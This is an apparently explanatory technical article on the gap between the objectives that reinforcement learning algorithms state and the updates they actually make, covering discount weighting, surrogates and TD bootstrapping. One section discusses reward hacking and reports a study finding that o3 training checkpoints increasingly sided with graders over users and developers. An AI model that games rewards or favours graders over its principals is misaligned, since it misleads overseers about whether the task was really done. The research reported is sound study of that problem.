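# What reinforcement learning algorithms actually optimize, compared with what they claim to optimize

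## What does it mean to say that an algorithm optimizes something?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. A paper that introduces a reinforcement learning algorithm usually names a quantity that the algorithm is meant to maximize, most often the expected total reward. But the code may leave out a factor, cap a ratio or replace an unknown quantity with an estimate, and each of these changes can alter the direction in which training moves the program. To find out what an algorithm optimizes, we therefore have to work out the update it makes and check whether that update increases the stated quantity, some other quantity or none at all.

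### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the program, or agent, observes a state and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, written θ.

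*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) uses an environment in which the agent makes at most two decisions. In state 1, it can continue or quit, and quitting ends the episode with no reward. Continuing leads to state 2, where the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing earns a reward of 1, and either choice ends the episode. Suppose the agent continues with probability *p* = 0.5 and presses the button in state 2 with probability *q* = 0.8, and that a separate policy parameter controls each probability.

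The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, discounted or not. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an episode in which the agent continues and then presses has a return of 0.9, because the reward arrives one step after the start. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favours earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Nota and Thomas remark that the discounted sum corresponds to few real tasks, although papers often state it as the objective.

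The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the current policy. State 2 has a value of 0.8, and state 1 has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The action value, *Q*, is the expected return after a particular action. In state 1, it is 0.72 for continuing and 0 for quitting. The advantage is the action value minus the state's value, so it is +0.36 for continuing and −0.36 for quitting.

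The importance ratio is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. If an update raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, continuing has a ratio of 1.2 and quitting has a ratio of 0.8. Training code uses these ratios to reweight data from a slightly older policy.

### The policy gradient theorem

In the example the expected discounted return is *J* = γ*pq*, or 0.36, and anyone can differentiate it. In a realistic environment nobody has such a formula. A change in the policy also changes which states the agent reaches, through dynamics that the designers may not know. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved that the gradient nevertheless has a form that a program can estimate from experience. In the notation now common, it is

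$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

To compute the policy gradient, we first find, for each action the agent takes, the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely. We multiply this change by the expected return after the action, and shrink it more the later the action came in the episode. Then we add up the results within each episode and average over episodes.

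The formula is practical because it contains no term for the shift in the states that the agent visits. The proof starts by differentiating the value of the first state. One part of the derivative comes from the change in action probabilities in that state. The rest comes only from the change in the value of the next state, because the rewards and the dynamics do not depend on θ. The same split applies at the next state, and so on to the end of the episode, so the derivative becomes a sum of the effects of changing the action probabilities in each state along the way. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) shows that the logarithm comes from multiplying and dividing by the probability of the action, which turns a sum over all actions into an average over the actions that the policy samples.

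REINFORCE, published by Ronald Williams in 1992, is the most direct use of this result. It runs a whole episode and replaces *Q* with the return that followed each action. In the example, the return is above zero only when the agent continues and presses, which happens with probability 0.4. If each probability is a sigmoid function of its parameter (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), the derivative of the log probability is 1 − *p* for continuing and 1 − *q* for pressing. A successful episode therefore gives an update of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the first parameter and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the second. Multiplying by 0.4 gives average updates of 0.18 and 0.072, which equal the derivatives of γ*pq*.

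The steps are correct on average but individually noisy. Six episodes in ten contribute nothing, and the other four produce large updates. Subtracting a baseline from *Q* reduces this noise. Sutton and colleagues showed that the average stays the same if the baseline depends on the state but not on the action. The usual choice is the state's value, which turns *Q* into the advantage. Episodes in which the agent quits then contribute too, because quitting has a negative advantage.

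An actor-critic method learns that value with a second model, the critic, alongside the policy, or actor. After each step, it can estimate the advantage as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. This lets it update the policy before the episode ends and makes the updates less noisy, but errors in the critic can bias them away from the gradient. Sutton and colleagues found a condition on the critic that removes this bias, but Lehmann observes that a learned advantage estimate typically introduces bias. The critic also learns from targets that contain its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

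### Writing an answer as a sequence of actions

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are trivial because each new token is added to the end of the text. The reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends the answer, when the reward is the score for the whole answer. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. The two-decision example can then stand for a prompt whose only correct answer is two tokens long. In that case, *p* and *q* are the chances of getting each token right, and the expected score is *pq* = 0.4.

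A single score for the whole answer makes the exact gradient hard to estimate. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, starts from the expected score of a complete answer, which it describes as what the team truly aims to optimize. The answers in a training batch usually come from a slightly older policy running on separate software, so an exact gradient needs the importance ratio of the whole answer. That ratio is the product of all the token ratios, and it varies too much to be useful. Common algorithms instead multiply the score by the sum of the token ratios.

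The sum is a first-order approximation to the product. If the two tokens in the example have ratios of 1.2 and 1.1, the exact ratio for the answer is 1.32, and the approximation is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. The error can be much larger for long answers. If a thousand tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 2.72, while the approximation gives 2. The two gradients are equal at the policy that produced the data, a property that *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002. The agreement weakens as training moves the policy away from that point.

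### Six things that go by one name

In ordinary talk, "what the algorithm optimizes" can refer to any of six things. Training a language model on mathematics problems involves all six.

| Term | In the mathematics run |
|---|---|
| What the designers want | Sound reasoning that reaches correct answers |
| Reward as written | 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, otherwise 0 |
| Stated objective | The expected reward, averaged over problems and over the model's possible answers |
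| Surrogate | The loss that the code differentiates, such as a sum of token ratios multiplied by scores |
| Update field | The average parameter change that the code would make at each setting of the parameters |
| Behaviour learned | What the model does after training, on these problems and on others |

A mismatch can arise at any step down the table. The answer key may accept a lucky guess by the model, so the reward does not match what the designers want. The reward does not fully determine the stated objective, because someone still has to choose how to weigh early rewards against late ones and easy problems against hard ones. At the last step, two models can follow the same update field from different starting points and learn different behaviour.

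The difference between what reinforcement learning algorithms are said to optimize and what they do optimize lies in the middle of the table, between the stated objective and the update field. The surrogate connects these two and is easily mistaken for an objective. Programmers generally build a surrogate for its gradient, so its value may mean very little, and a falling loss need not indicate a better policy. Each surrogate is also specific to one batch of data. Once the parameters change, the policy produces different data, and the next batch defines a new surrogate. Each step can therefore follow the gradient of its own surrogate even if the steps together don't follow the gradient of any single function.

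### Two senses of "effective objective"

The effective objective is what the update field actually optimizes. In the first and stronger sense, it is a function whose gradient equals the expected update. Davis and Recht give an example in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). They consider training in which each answer is either right or wrong, and the code samples several answers to a question and multiplies the gradient for each by a weight. If the weight depends only on whether the answer is right and on how many of the others are right, the average update is exactly the gradient of some function of the model's probability of answering that question correctly.

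The choice of weights determines which function the algorithm optimizes. Plain REINFORCE gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0, and it optimizes the success probability. Some methods use the same reward but average over only the correct answers, dividing by the number of correct answers instead of the total number of samples. When the number of samples is large, these methods optimize a function close to the logarithm of the success probability. If a model succeeds 10 percent of the time on one question and 90 percent on another, a gain of one percentage point counts equally on both under plain REINFORCE, but about nine times as much on the harder question under the logarithm.

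When such a function exists and is smooth and bounded above, its gradient shrinks to zero by standard theory, given suitable step sizes and noise. This doesn't guarantee the best policy, since the algorithm may settle at one that is only locally optimal.

An algorithm's update may not be the gradient of any function. If we move the parameters around a closed loop, we can multiply the length of each small step by the update's component in that direction and add up the results. For a gradient, the total is zero because the function has the same value at the start and end of the loop. For an update built from estimates, caps and reweighted samples, the total may not be zero, and then there is no function whose gradient the algorithm follows. Nota and Thomas proved that this can happen with a very common simplification of the policy gradient.

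The second sense of effective objective, the condition that holds where the algorithm converges, covers such cases. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train a critic, is an example. It moves each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and its expected update is not in general the gradient of any function. Under standard assumptions, it still converges to a unique point when the policy is fixed, the environment is finite with states that keep recurring, and the estimates are linear in fixed features. At that point, computing the one-step targets from the estimates and finding the best fit that the features allow gives the same estimates again. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general, where the procedure can diverge.

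"At rest" sometimes describes the policy rather than the parameters. In the two-decision example, the gradient is positive at every finite parameter setting, so the parameters grow forever while *p* and *q* approach 1. In such cases, the condition applies to the limiting policy.

### Bad rewards and policies with other aims

A badly written reward is a separate problem from a faulty optimizer, where the optimizer is everything in training other than the reward, the data and the starting model. The optimizer can go wrong even when the reward is perfect. If the answer key contains a mistake, an algorithm that followed the exact gradient of expected reward would still teach the model the mistaken answer. Such mistakes can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on the reward as written but fails to do what its designers wanted.

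What a policy pursues after training is a separate question. According to an influential argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, reward is not the trained agent's optimization target. In the policy gradient formula, reward appears only in a multiplier on the change that makes an action more likely. Reward strengthens whatever internal computation produced the action, which doesn't require the policy to represent or seek reward. Selecting for high reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it during training. In one well-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

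The main reply accepts that agents don't seek reward by definition, but argues that training favours those that do. When doing the task as intended doesn't earn the most reward, a policy that predicts what will score well and does that will outscore one that sticks to the task, so gradient descent should tend to select it. *when is reward ever the optimization target* adds that even an algorithm as simple as REINFORCE can train a network that itself plans how to get reward. Language models have also learned about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen behaviour that uses this knowledge.

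*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) lends the reply some support. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents that implied opposite grader preferences, set against the preferences of the user or the developer, and measured how differently the two copies behaved. The tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the preference between other authorities changed comparatively little. The measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

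That debate is about the behaviour a model learns, so settling it would not explain the update field. An exact policy gradient or a distorted update could produce either a model that seeks reward or one that simply does the task.

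## What is optimized when the discount weighting is dropped?

The policy gradient formula contains the discount factor in two places, but most programs keep only one of them. The result is generally not the gradient of any function, including the undiscounted return, though papers often present it as the gradient of the expected discounted return.

### Two discounts in one formula

The discounted objective requires two discounts. The first is inside the action value *Q* and shrinks each reward according to how many steps after the action it arrives. The second is the outer weight γ^t, which shrinks an action's whole contribution according to how far into the episode the agent took it. A reward that arrives *k* steps after an action at step *t* comes *t* + *k* steps after the start, so it counts for γ^(t+k). The action value supplies only γ^k, and the outer weight supplies the remaining γ^t.

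At γ = 0.99, the outer weight is 0.37 at step 100 and below 0.01 at step 500. An exact discounted gradient therefore makes almost no use of the later part of a long episode.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical short program for REINFORCE. The program works backwards through an episode to compute the discounted return after each action, then rescales these returns to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It multiplies each rescaled return by the log probability of its action and adds up the results, without weighting any of them by γ^t. The rescaling is a separate change from dropping this weighting.

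In larger systems, the discount weighting is lost through sampling. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, stores steps from many episodes in a buffer and trains on batches drawn from it. Every step is equally likely to be drawn, however late in its episode it occurred. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) points out that states appear in a large buffer in proportion to how often the policy visits them, whereas the policy gradient theorem requires giving early visits more weight.

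Without the outer weight, the expected update is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the subscript on *Q* marks the inner discount that remains. We can call *F* the unweighted update.

### The symmetry test

Nota and Thomas asked whether *F* might be the gradient of some function other than the discounted return. Their proof that it need not be, which they revised in October 2026, uses the fact that the order in which a smooth function is differentiated doesn't affect its second derivatives. If *F* were the gradient of a smooth function *J* of two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, its components would be the derivatives of *J* with respect to each parameter. The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ would therefore equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁.

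The table of all such rates is called the Jacobian, and it is symmetric when the two rates in each pair are equal. If an update's Jacobian is not symmetric, the update is not the gradient of any function.

Their counterexample is the two-decision environment, in which the agent continues with probability *p* and then presses the button with probability *q*. If *p*′ and *q*′ are the slopes of the sigmoid functions that set these probabilities, the unweighted update is (γ*p*′*q*, *pq*′). The discount appears only in the first component because the reward comes one step after the first choice but immediately after the second.

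At θ = (0, 0), both probabilities are 0.5 and both slopes are 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the three candidate updates are:

| Update | Change to θ₁ | Change to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted update | 0.1125 | 0.125 |
| Gradient of the discounted return | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The unweighted update matches the discounted gradient in its first component and the undiscounted gradient in its second. The first component changes with θ₂ at a rate of 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05625, and the second changes with θ₁ at a rate of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The difference is 0.00625, and in general it is (1 − γ)*p*′*q*′, which is positive at every finite parameter setting when γ is below 1. The two rates would be equal if the update were the gradient of some function, so no such function exists, even within a small region.

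Integrating the update around a closed loop also shows that it is not a gradient. Suppose *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while *q* stays at 0.2, then *q* rises to 0.8, *p* falls back to 0.2, and *q* falls back to 0.2. The four legs contribute 0.108, 0.48, −0.432 and −0.12, for a total of 0.036. The total for a gradient would be 0.

The proof covers only updates summed over whole episodes, with data from the current policy and exact action values. Its conclusion does not hold in some environments, such as those with one-step episodes, where the outer weight is always 1. PPO's surrogate for a single fixed batch also has a well-defined gradient, because the data do not change during differentiation.

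As with temporal-difference learning, the lack of an objective is not always harmful. In the two-decision environment, both components of the update are always positive, so *p* and *q* approach 1, which is the best policy with or without discounting.

### What the update leaves out

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how far the unweighted update is from the undiscounted gradient. The undiscounted return equals a weighted sum of the states' discounted values. Each state's weight is the probability that an episode starts there plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits.

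In the example at θ = (0, 0), state 1 has a weight of 1 and a discounted value of 0.225. State 2 has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and a value of 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25, which equals the probability of continuing and then pressing.

A change in the policy affects this sum by changing the value of each state and how often the agent visits it. The unweighted update includes only the first effect. In the example, raising θ₁ also makes the agent visit state 2 more often, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to the undiscounted gradient. This is the difference between 0.125 and 0.1125 in the table.

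The unweighted update is therefore the gradient of the undiscounted return with one term missing. That term contains the factor 1 − γ and is part of the credit an action deserves for leading to better states.

### An update that leads to the worst policy

The missing piece can be large enough to reverse the direction of learning. In a second environment from Nota and Thomas, the agent chooses twice between the same two actions, A and B. At the first choice, A earns +1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and then +100, while B earns +2 and then −100. Choosing A both times totals 99, and choosing B both times totals −99. A single parameter sets the probability *p* of choosing A in every state, and the discount factor is 0, so only immediate rewards count in the action values.

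The first choice pushes *p* up by 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the second pushes it down by 4*p*(1 − *p*), because the immediate rewards there favour B and the inner discount gives the 100 too little weight to change that. The net update is −2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative at every finite parameter setting, so the parameter keeps falling and the policy approaches choosing B every time. The discounted return tends to −1 and the undiscounted return to −99, the lowest values any policy can reach.

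Both true gradients have the opposite sign. The discounted gradient gives the second choice a weight of zero, which leaves +2*p*(1 − *p*). The undiscounted gradient is +198*p*(1 − *p*). In Nota's decomposition, the missing term is 200*p*(1 − *p*), the credit for reaching the +100 and avoiding the −100. Subtracting this term from the undiscounted gradient gives −2*p*(1 − *p*).

The result depends on the shared parameter. With a separate parameter for each choice, the agent would learn A first and B second. Its discounted return would approach 1, the best possible, and its undiscounted return would approach 1 + 2 − 100 = −97. This is the familiar short-sightedness of an agent with a low discount factor. When both choices share a parameter, the second choice has the stronger effect on it and so also determines the first. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so training in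 one state routinely changes behaviour in others. The same happens when an agent cannot tell two states apart.

Nota and Thomas note that long tasks allow similar examples at discount factors of 0.99 or higher, not just at the extreme of 0. Suppose that 100 uneventful steps separate the two choices and that the +100 or −100 arrives 500 steps after the second. At γ = 0.99, those delayed rewards shrink to about ±0.66 in the action values. The first choice then pushes towards A with a strength of 2, and the second pushes towards B with a strength of 2.7, so the unweighted update still moves towards B. The discounted gradient multiplies the second push by 0.37 and therefore moves towards A. The undiscounted gradient also moves towards A.

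### Claims in eight papers

Nota and Thomas also checked how researchers describe the update. They examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library, to avoid hand-picking papers. For each algorithm, they read the paper and several implementations. All eight algorithms omit the explicit outer weight, but only one of the papers acknowledged the omission.

Two papers made false statements about gradients. The 2016 A3C paper described the log-probability gradient times the discounted return from step *t* as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that return's expected value. The 2017 ACKTR paper gave the gradient of the discounted objective as a formula without the outer weight. Nota and Thomas judged the claims in three other papers misleading to varying degrees. Their survey covers descriptions of the algorithms and doesn't prove that all eight follow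 the unweighted update exactly. Several reuse old data or add other terms.

The confusion persists in *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language model agents over several turns. It includes a proof that one popular estimator is biased when γ is below 1, but the "true gradient" used to measure that bias itself lacks the outer weight.

Another paper in the survey, on the algorithm SAC, states that discounted policy gradients usually optimize average reward, the long-run reward per step in a task that never ends. It cites *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014), which showed something narrower about natural actor-critic methods. These methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. Without the outer weight, they follow the average-reward gradient provided that each state's value, multiplied by the change in how often the policy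 visits that state, sums to zero over all states.

The condition holds if the policy has no influence on which states occur. This is a strong requirement, because agents usually act in order to influence them. The condition also applies only to tasks without episodes, because once an episode ends, the agent stays in the terminal state forever and the long-run average is the same for every policy.

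Thomas's experiment shows the effect in a case where the policy cannot influence the states. The state starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 at each step until it reaches 1. The reward is highest when the action equals the state, but the policy has only one parameter, its mean action, which is the same in every state. Without discounting, the best value for this parameter is 0.5. With γ = 0.5, almost all of the discounted return comes from the first few steps, and the best value falls to about 0.01. Algorithms with the outer weight found this new optimum, but those without it stayed near 0.5, so lowering γ hardly changed what they optimized.

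Thomas nevertheless recommended the corrected algorithms only where maximizing the discounted return is essential, because the outer weight shrinks so fast that these algorithms learn little from most of the data.

### When the missing weight helps

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, measured the effect by training PPO on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They tuned the learning rate separately for each variant and averaged 30 runs for each learning curve.

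Zhang and colleagues first ran experiments with the undiscounted return as the goal. The theory then calls for no discounting anywhere, but a critic with a discount factor below 1 always did best, and setting it to 1 usually lowered performance. The standard explanation is that discounting reduces noise, since a discounted return depends less on distant random events. Zhang and colleagues found that noise did not fully explain the results. They gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should reduce noise, but with a discount factor of 1 this significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks. The critic seemed to make poor predictions in states on which it had not trained. They interpret this to mean that values over a long horizon are harder for a network to represent.

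A second set of experiments took the discounted return as the goal and compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, a version that restores the outer weight γ^t. Each of the 12 tasks combined a robot with a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in eight of them, even though the score was the discounted return, which DisPPO is meant to maximize.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage to representation learning, meaning that late steps help the network learn useful internal features. To test this, they built a network with two outputs on a shared body. The first output controlled the robot and learned with the correct weight, γ^t. The second learned with the remaining weight, 1 − γ^t, and could affect the robot's behaviour only by shaping the shared body. In five of the eight tasks where ordinary PPO had won, the two-output network roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training. In the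 other three, all with the Ant robot and low discount factors, its gain over DisPPO was unclear.

If this explanation is right, training on late steps should hurt performance when they require different behaviour from early ones. The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of the reward once γ^t fell below 0.05. At γ = 0.95 that happens after 59 steps, so the reversed rewards barely affect the discounted return. Ordinary PPO then did much worse than DisPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. The two-output network did about as well as DisPPO, because the late rewards never directly trained the output that controlled its behaviour.

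These results are consistent with the environment in which the unweighted update leads to the worst policy. In both, late steps change parameters that early steps also use. A robot running forward faces much the same problem at step 50 and step 500, so each late step is effectively another example of the early task, and the unweighted update gains data without much distortion. But when early and late steps conflict, the late steps can outweigh the early ones, even though the stated objective gives late steps almost no weight.

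### Guarantees and their conditions

Theory offers some reassurance too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the unweighted update reaches the best possible discounted return when the policy is tabular, which means that each state has its own separate parameters. They scale the update by episode length, but this leaves its direction unchanged. The proof assumes:

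- a finite environment and exact expected updates with a constant step size;
- a chance of starting in every non-terminal state;
- episodes that always end or, in tasks without episodes, a policy that keeps returning to every state without falling into a fixed cycle.

The theorem holds because, in a tabular policy, the outer weight affects how fast the policy learns in each state but can't make one state's updates override another's. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) gives the general condition for convergence with such policies: the weights on each state's updates must sum to infinity over training. Many weightings satisfy this condition, including the discounted and undiscounted ones.

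The theorem is consistent with both the example with the worst returns and the symmetry result. It doesn't cover the example, which uses one parameter for all states, and an update can reach the best policy without being the gradient of any function.

Dropping the discount weighting can even speed up learning in the tabular case. Wang and colleagues show that if every state has a single best action, the final learning speeds depend on how often the best policy visits each state. The unweighted update is faster if the ratio of a state's share of visits under discounting to its share without discounting, averaged over all states, is below 1. With two states, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 under discounting and 0.6 and 0.4 without it give an average of 0.92. Swapping the two sets of shares gives 1.375, so the unweighted update is slower.

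The guarantees for neural networks are weaker. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the unweighted direction and the exact discounted one shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, if the policy's derivatives are bounded. With a smoothness assumption and small enough steps, training repeatedly comes close to points where the discounted gradient is nearly zero. Nota proved a similar result for the undiscounted return in 2022. If γ rises towards 1 at a rate tied to the shrinking step size, the unweighted update converges to a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero. That proof also needs a smoothness condition, which Nota concedes standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

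The longer the task, the closer γ must be to 1 for the discounted and undiscounted shares of visits to nearly match. Wang and colleagues bound the total difference between these shares. That difference can never exceed 2, but for episodes with a limit of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, their bound is about 20, so it is uninformative. At this length, the bound becomes informative only when γ is above 0.999. The actual difference can also be large. At γ = 0.99, it is 1.34 if every episode lasts 1,000 steps and no state recurs.

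Wang and colleagues also trained small neural networks on two grid worlds and a swinging-arm task, with 10 runs per setting. The corrected and uncorrected versions generally became more alike as the discount factor γ rose. At lower values of γ, the uncorrected version often learned faster, though in some settings the corrected one improved faster at first.

### Restoring the weight with less noise

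For those who want the discounted objective, Che and colleagues offer a correction that wastes less data than γ^t. They average the outer weight over all the times at which the policy visits a state. If an agent at γ = 0.99 visits the same state at steps 0 and 100, the usual correction gives the two visits weights of 1 and 0.37, while the averaged correction gives both 0.68. The expected update stays correct up to a constant factor, and sampled updates are less noisy because the weight no longer depends on when a sample was taken.

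In practice, a second network has to learn these averages. On a two-state problem where the uncorrected update learns a poor policy, Che and colleagues' method learned the best one. It also matched or exceeded the original algorithms on several standard control benchmarks.

Another option is to change the stated objective. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) defines its goal as the undiscounted return and treats γ as an algorithm setting; lowering it reduces noise but adds bias. This describes the usual code more accurately than a claim to maximize discounted return, although the bias remains whenever γ is below 1.

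### Language models

Language model training usually sets γ to 1, which makes the outer weight 1 at every token. Dropping the weight then changes nothing, and with exact action values the update is the true gradient of the expected score. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) develops theory for this undiscounted case. If the update in such a run differs from the gradient of the stated objective, the difference must have another cause, such as clipping, normalization or data from an older policy.

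The problem returns if a team sets γ below 1, for example to encourage an agent to solve tasks quickly. Suppose that a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 1 at the last token, and that γ = 0.999. The exact discounted gradient multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by the same factor, 0.37, because the outer discount covers the delay before the token and the inner discount covers the rest of the delay until the reward. Without the outer discount, the factor rises from 0.37 at the first token to 1 at the last. The update then gives more weight to the end of the answer than to the beginning, unlike the exact gradient of the discounted objective.

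## What does bootstrapping aim at?

The policy gradient depends on action values, which the theory above mostly assumed were exact. In practice a critic estimates them, usually by bootstrapping. Such a critic does not generally learn the most accurate values it can represent. It can also learn the values of a different task or a different policy, and the agent may then prefer actions with lower true values.

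### A target that moves

Let *V*(*s*) be the critic's estimate for state *s*, and let *w* stand for the critic's parameters. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives reward *r*, temporal-difference (TD) learning makes an update in three steps:

1. It computes the target, *r* + γ*V*(*s*′).
2. It subtracts the current estimate *V*(*s*) to get the TD error, δ.
3. It changes *w* by αδ∇*V*(*s*), where α is the step size and ∇*V*(*s*) is the gradient of the estimate with respect to *w*.

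The target also depends on *w*, so true gradient descent on ½δ² would change the parameters by αδ(∇*V*(*s*) − γ∇*V*(*s*′)). TD learning drops the second term and treats the target as a fixed label, so researchers call it a semi-gradient method. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) describes each step as ordinary regression towards a frozen target, but the step also moves the target.

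Restoring the missing term gives full gradient descent on the average of δ², which includes the variance of the target. Training therefore also penalizes a critic for giving different values to possible next states, even when those values are right.

The symmetry test that Nota and Thomas applied to the policy update also works here. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) point out in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* that the Jacobian of the expected TD update is typically not symmetric. For example, three states might form a loop in which 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 1, with a separate parameter for each state. Raising the estimate for state 2 raises the target for state 1, but raising the estimate for state 1 does not change the update for state 2. The update is therefore not the gradient of any function, although in this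 case it still converges to the true values.

### The fixed point with linear features

A linear critic multiplies fixed features of each state by its parameters and adds up the results. It comes to rest where

$$\hat V=\Pi\,T\hat V$$

The operator *T* replaces each value estimate with its expected one-step target. Π then projects the result onto the closest values that the features can represent, measured by squared error weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The projected Bellman fixed point is the set of values that these two steps together leave unchanged. A least-squares fit would instead apply Π to the true values.

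An example with two states, X and Y, shows the difference. From either state, the next state is X or Y with equal probability. Leaving X earns a reward of 1, leaving Y earns 0, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 5.5 for X and 4.5 for Y. The critic has a single parameter, *w*, and estimates the value of X as *w* and of Y as 2*w*, so it cannot represent both values correctly. The least-squares fit to the true values is *w* = 2.9.

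TD learning settles on a different weight from the least-squares fit. The next state's estimate averages 1.5*w*, or 1.35*w* after discounting, so the average TD error is 1 + 0.35*w* in X and −0.65*w* in Y. The update multiplies each error by the state's feature, which doubles the error in Y. The weighted errors sum to 1 − 0.95*w*, which is zero at *w* ≈ 1.05. The root-mean-square error of the value estimates is 3.57 at this weight, compared with 2.06 at the least-squares fit.

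A setting called λ allows compromises between bootstrapping and using the full return. The critic's target becomes a weighted average of targets that bootstrap after one real reward, after two, and so on. Raising λ from 0 to 1 shifts weight toward targets that use more real rewards. At λ = 1 the target is the full return, and the critic no longer bootstraps. In the example, λ = 0.95 gives *w* ≈ 2.73, and λ = 1 gives the least-squares value of 2.9.

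For plain TD learning, with λ = 0, the error has a limit:

$$\|\hat V-V^\pi\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\|\Pi V^\pi-V^\pi\|$$

The right-hand norm is the error of the least-squares fit. The bound follows because *T* multiplies the distance between any two sets of values by at most γ, and the projection never increases it. The factor in front is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. In the example, the actual ratio of the two norms is 1.7.

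Bhandari and colleagues also note that the fixed point of TD learning minimizes the mean-squared projected Bellman error, which measures the gap between the estimates and their projected targets. TD learning thus reaches the minimum of this error without following its gradient. Gradient TD methods are a separate family designed to follow that gradient.

### When the estimates diverge

The convergence guarantee requires the training data to contain states in the same proportions as the policy visits them. Suppose that 90 percent of the data in the example comes from X, perhaps because another policy collected it. The expected update becomes 0.9(1 + 0.35*w*) − 0.1(1.3*w*) = 0.9 + 0.185*w*. This is positive at *w* = 0 and increases with *w*, so an estimate that starts at zero grows without limit. Each increase in *w* raises the target for X by 1.35 times as much, and there is too little data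 from Y to offset this.

Neural-network critics lack this guarantee even on the policy's own data. However, Settai and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer networks converge if added noise and regularization pull the parameters towards the best fit to the current target faster than the target moves. They also bound the bias that the noise and regularization introduce into the learned values.

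### Time limits

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one. If the task itself ended there, the target for the last step should be the final reward alone. If the program cut the episode off, the target should also include γ*V*(*s*′), because more rewards would have followed. A program that treats every cut-off as an ending trains the critic on targets that leave out those later rewards.

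Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1 and staying put cost nothing. Episodes started in random cells and stopped at a goal or after three steps. Three agents learned a table of action values with γ = 0.99:

- The standard agent treated cut-offs as endings and could not see the remaining time. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps to get there.
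- The second agent could see the remaining time. It went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for a three-step task.
- The third agent kept bootstrapping at cut-offs. It headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy for a task with no time limit.

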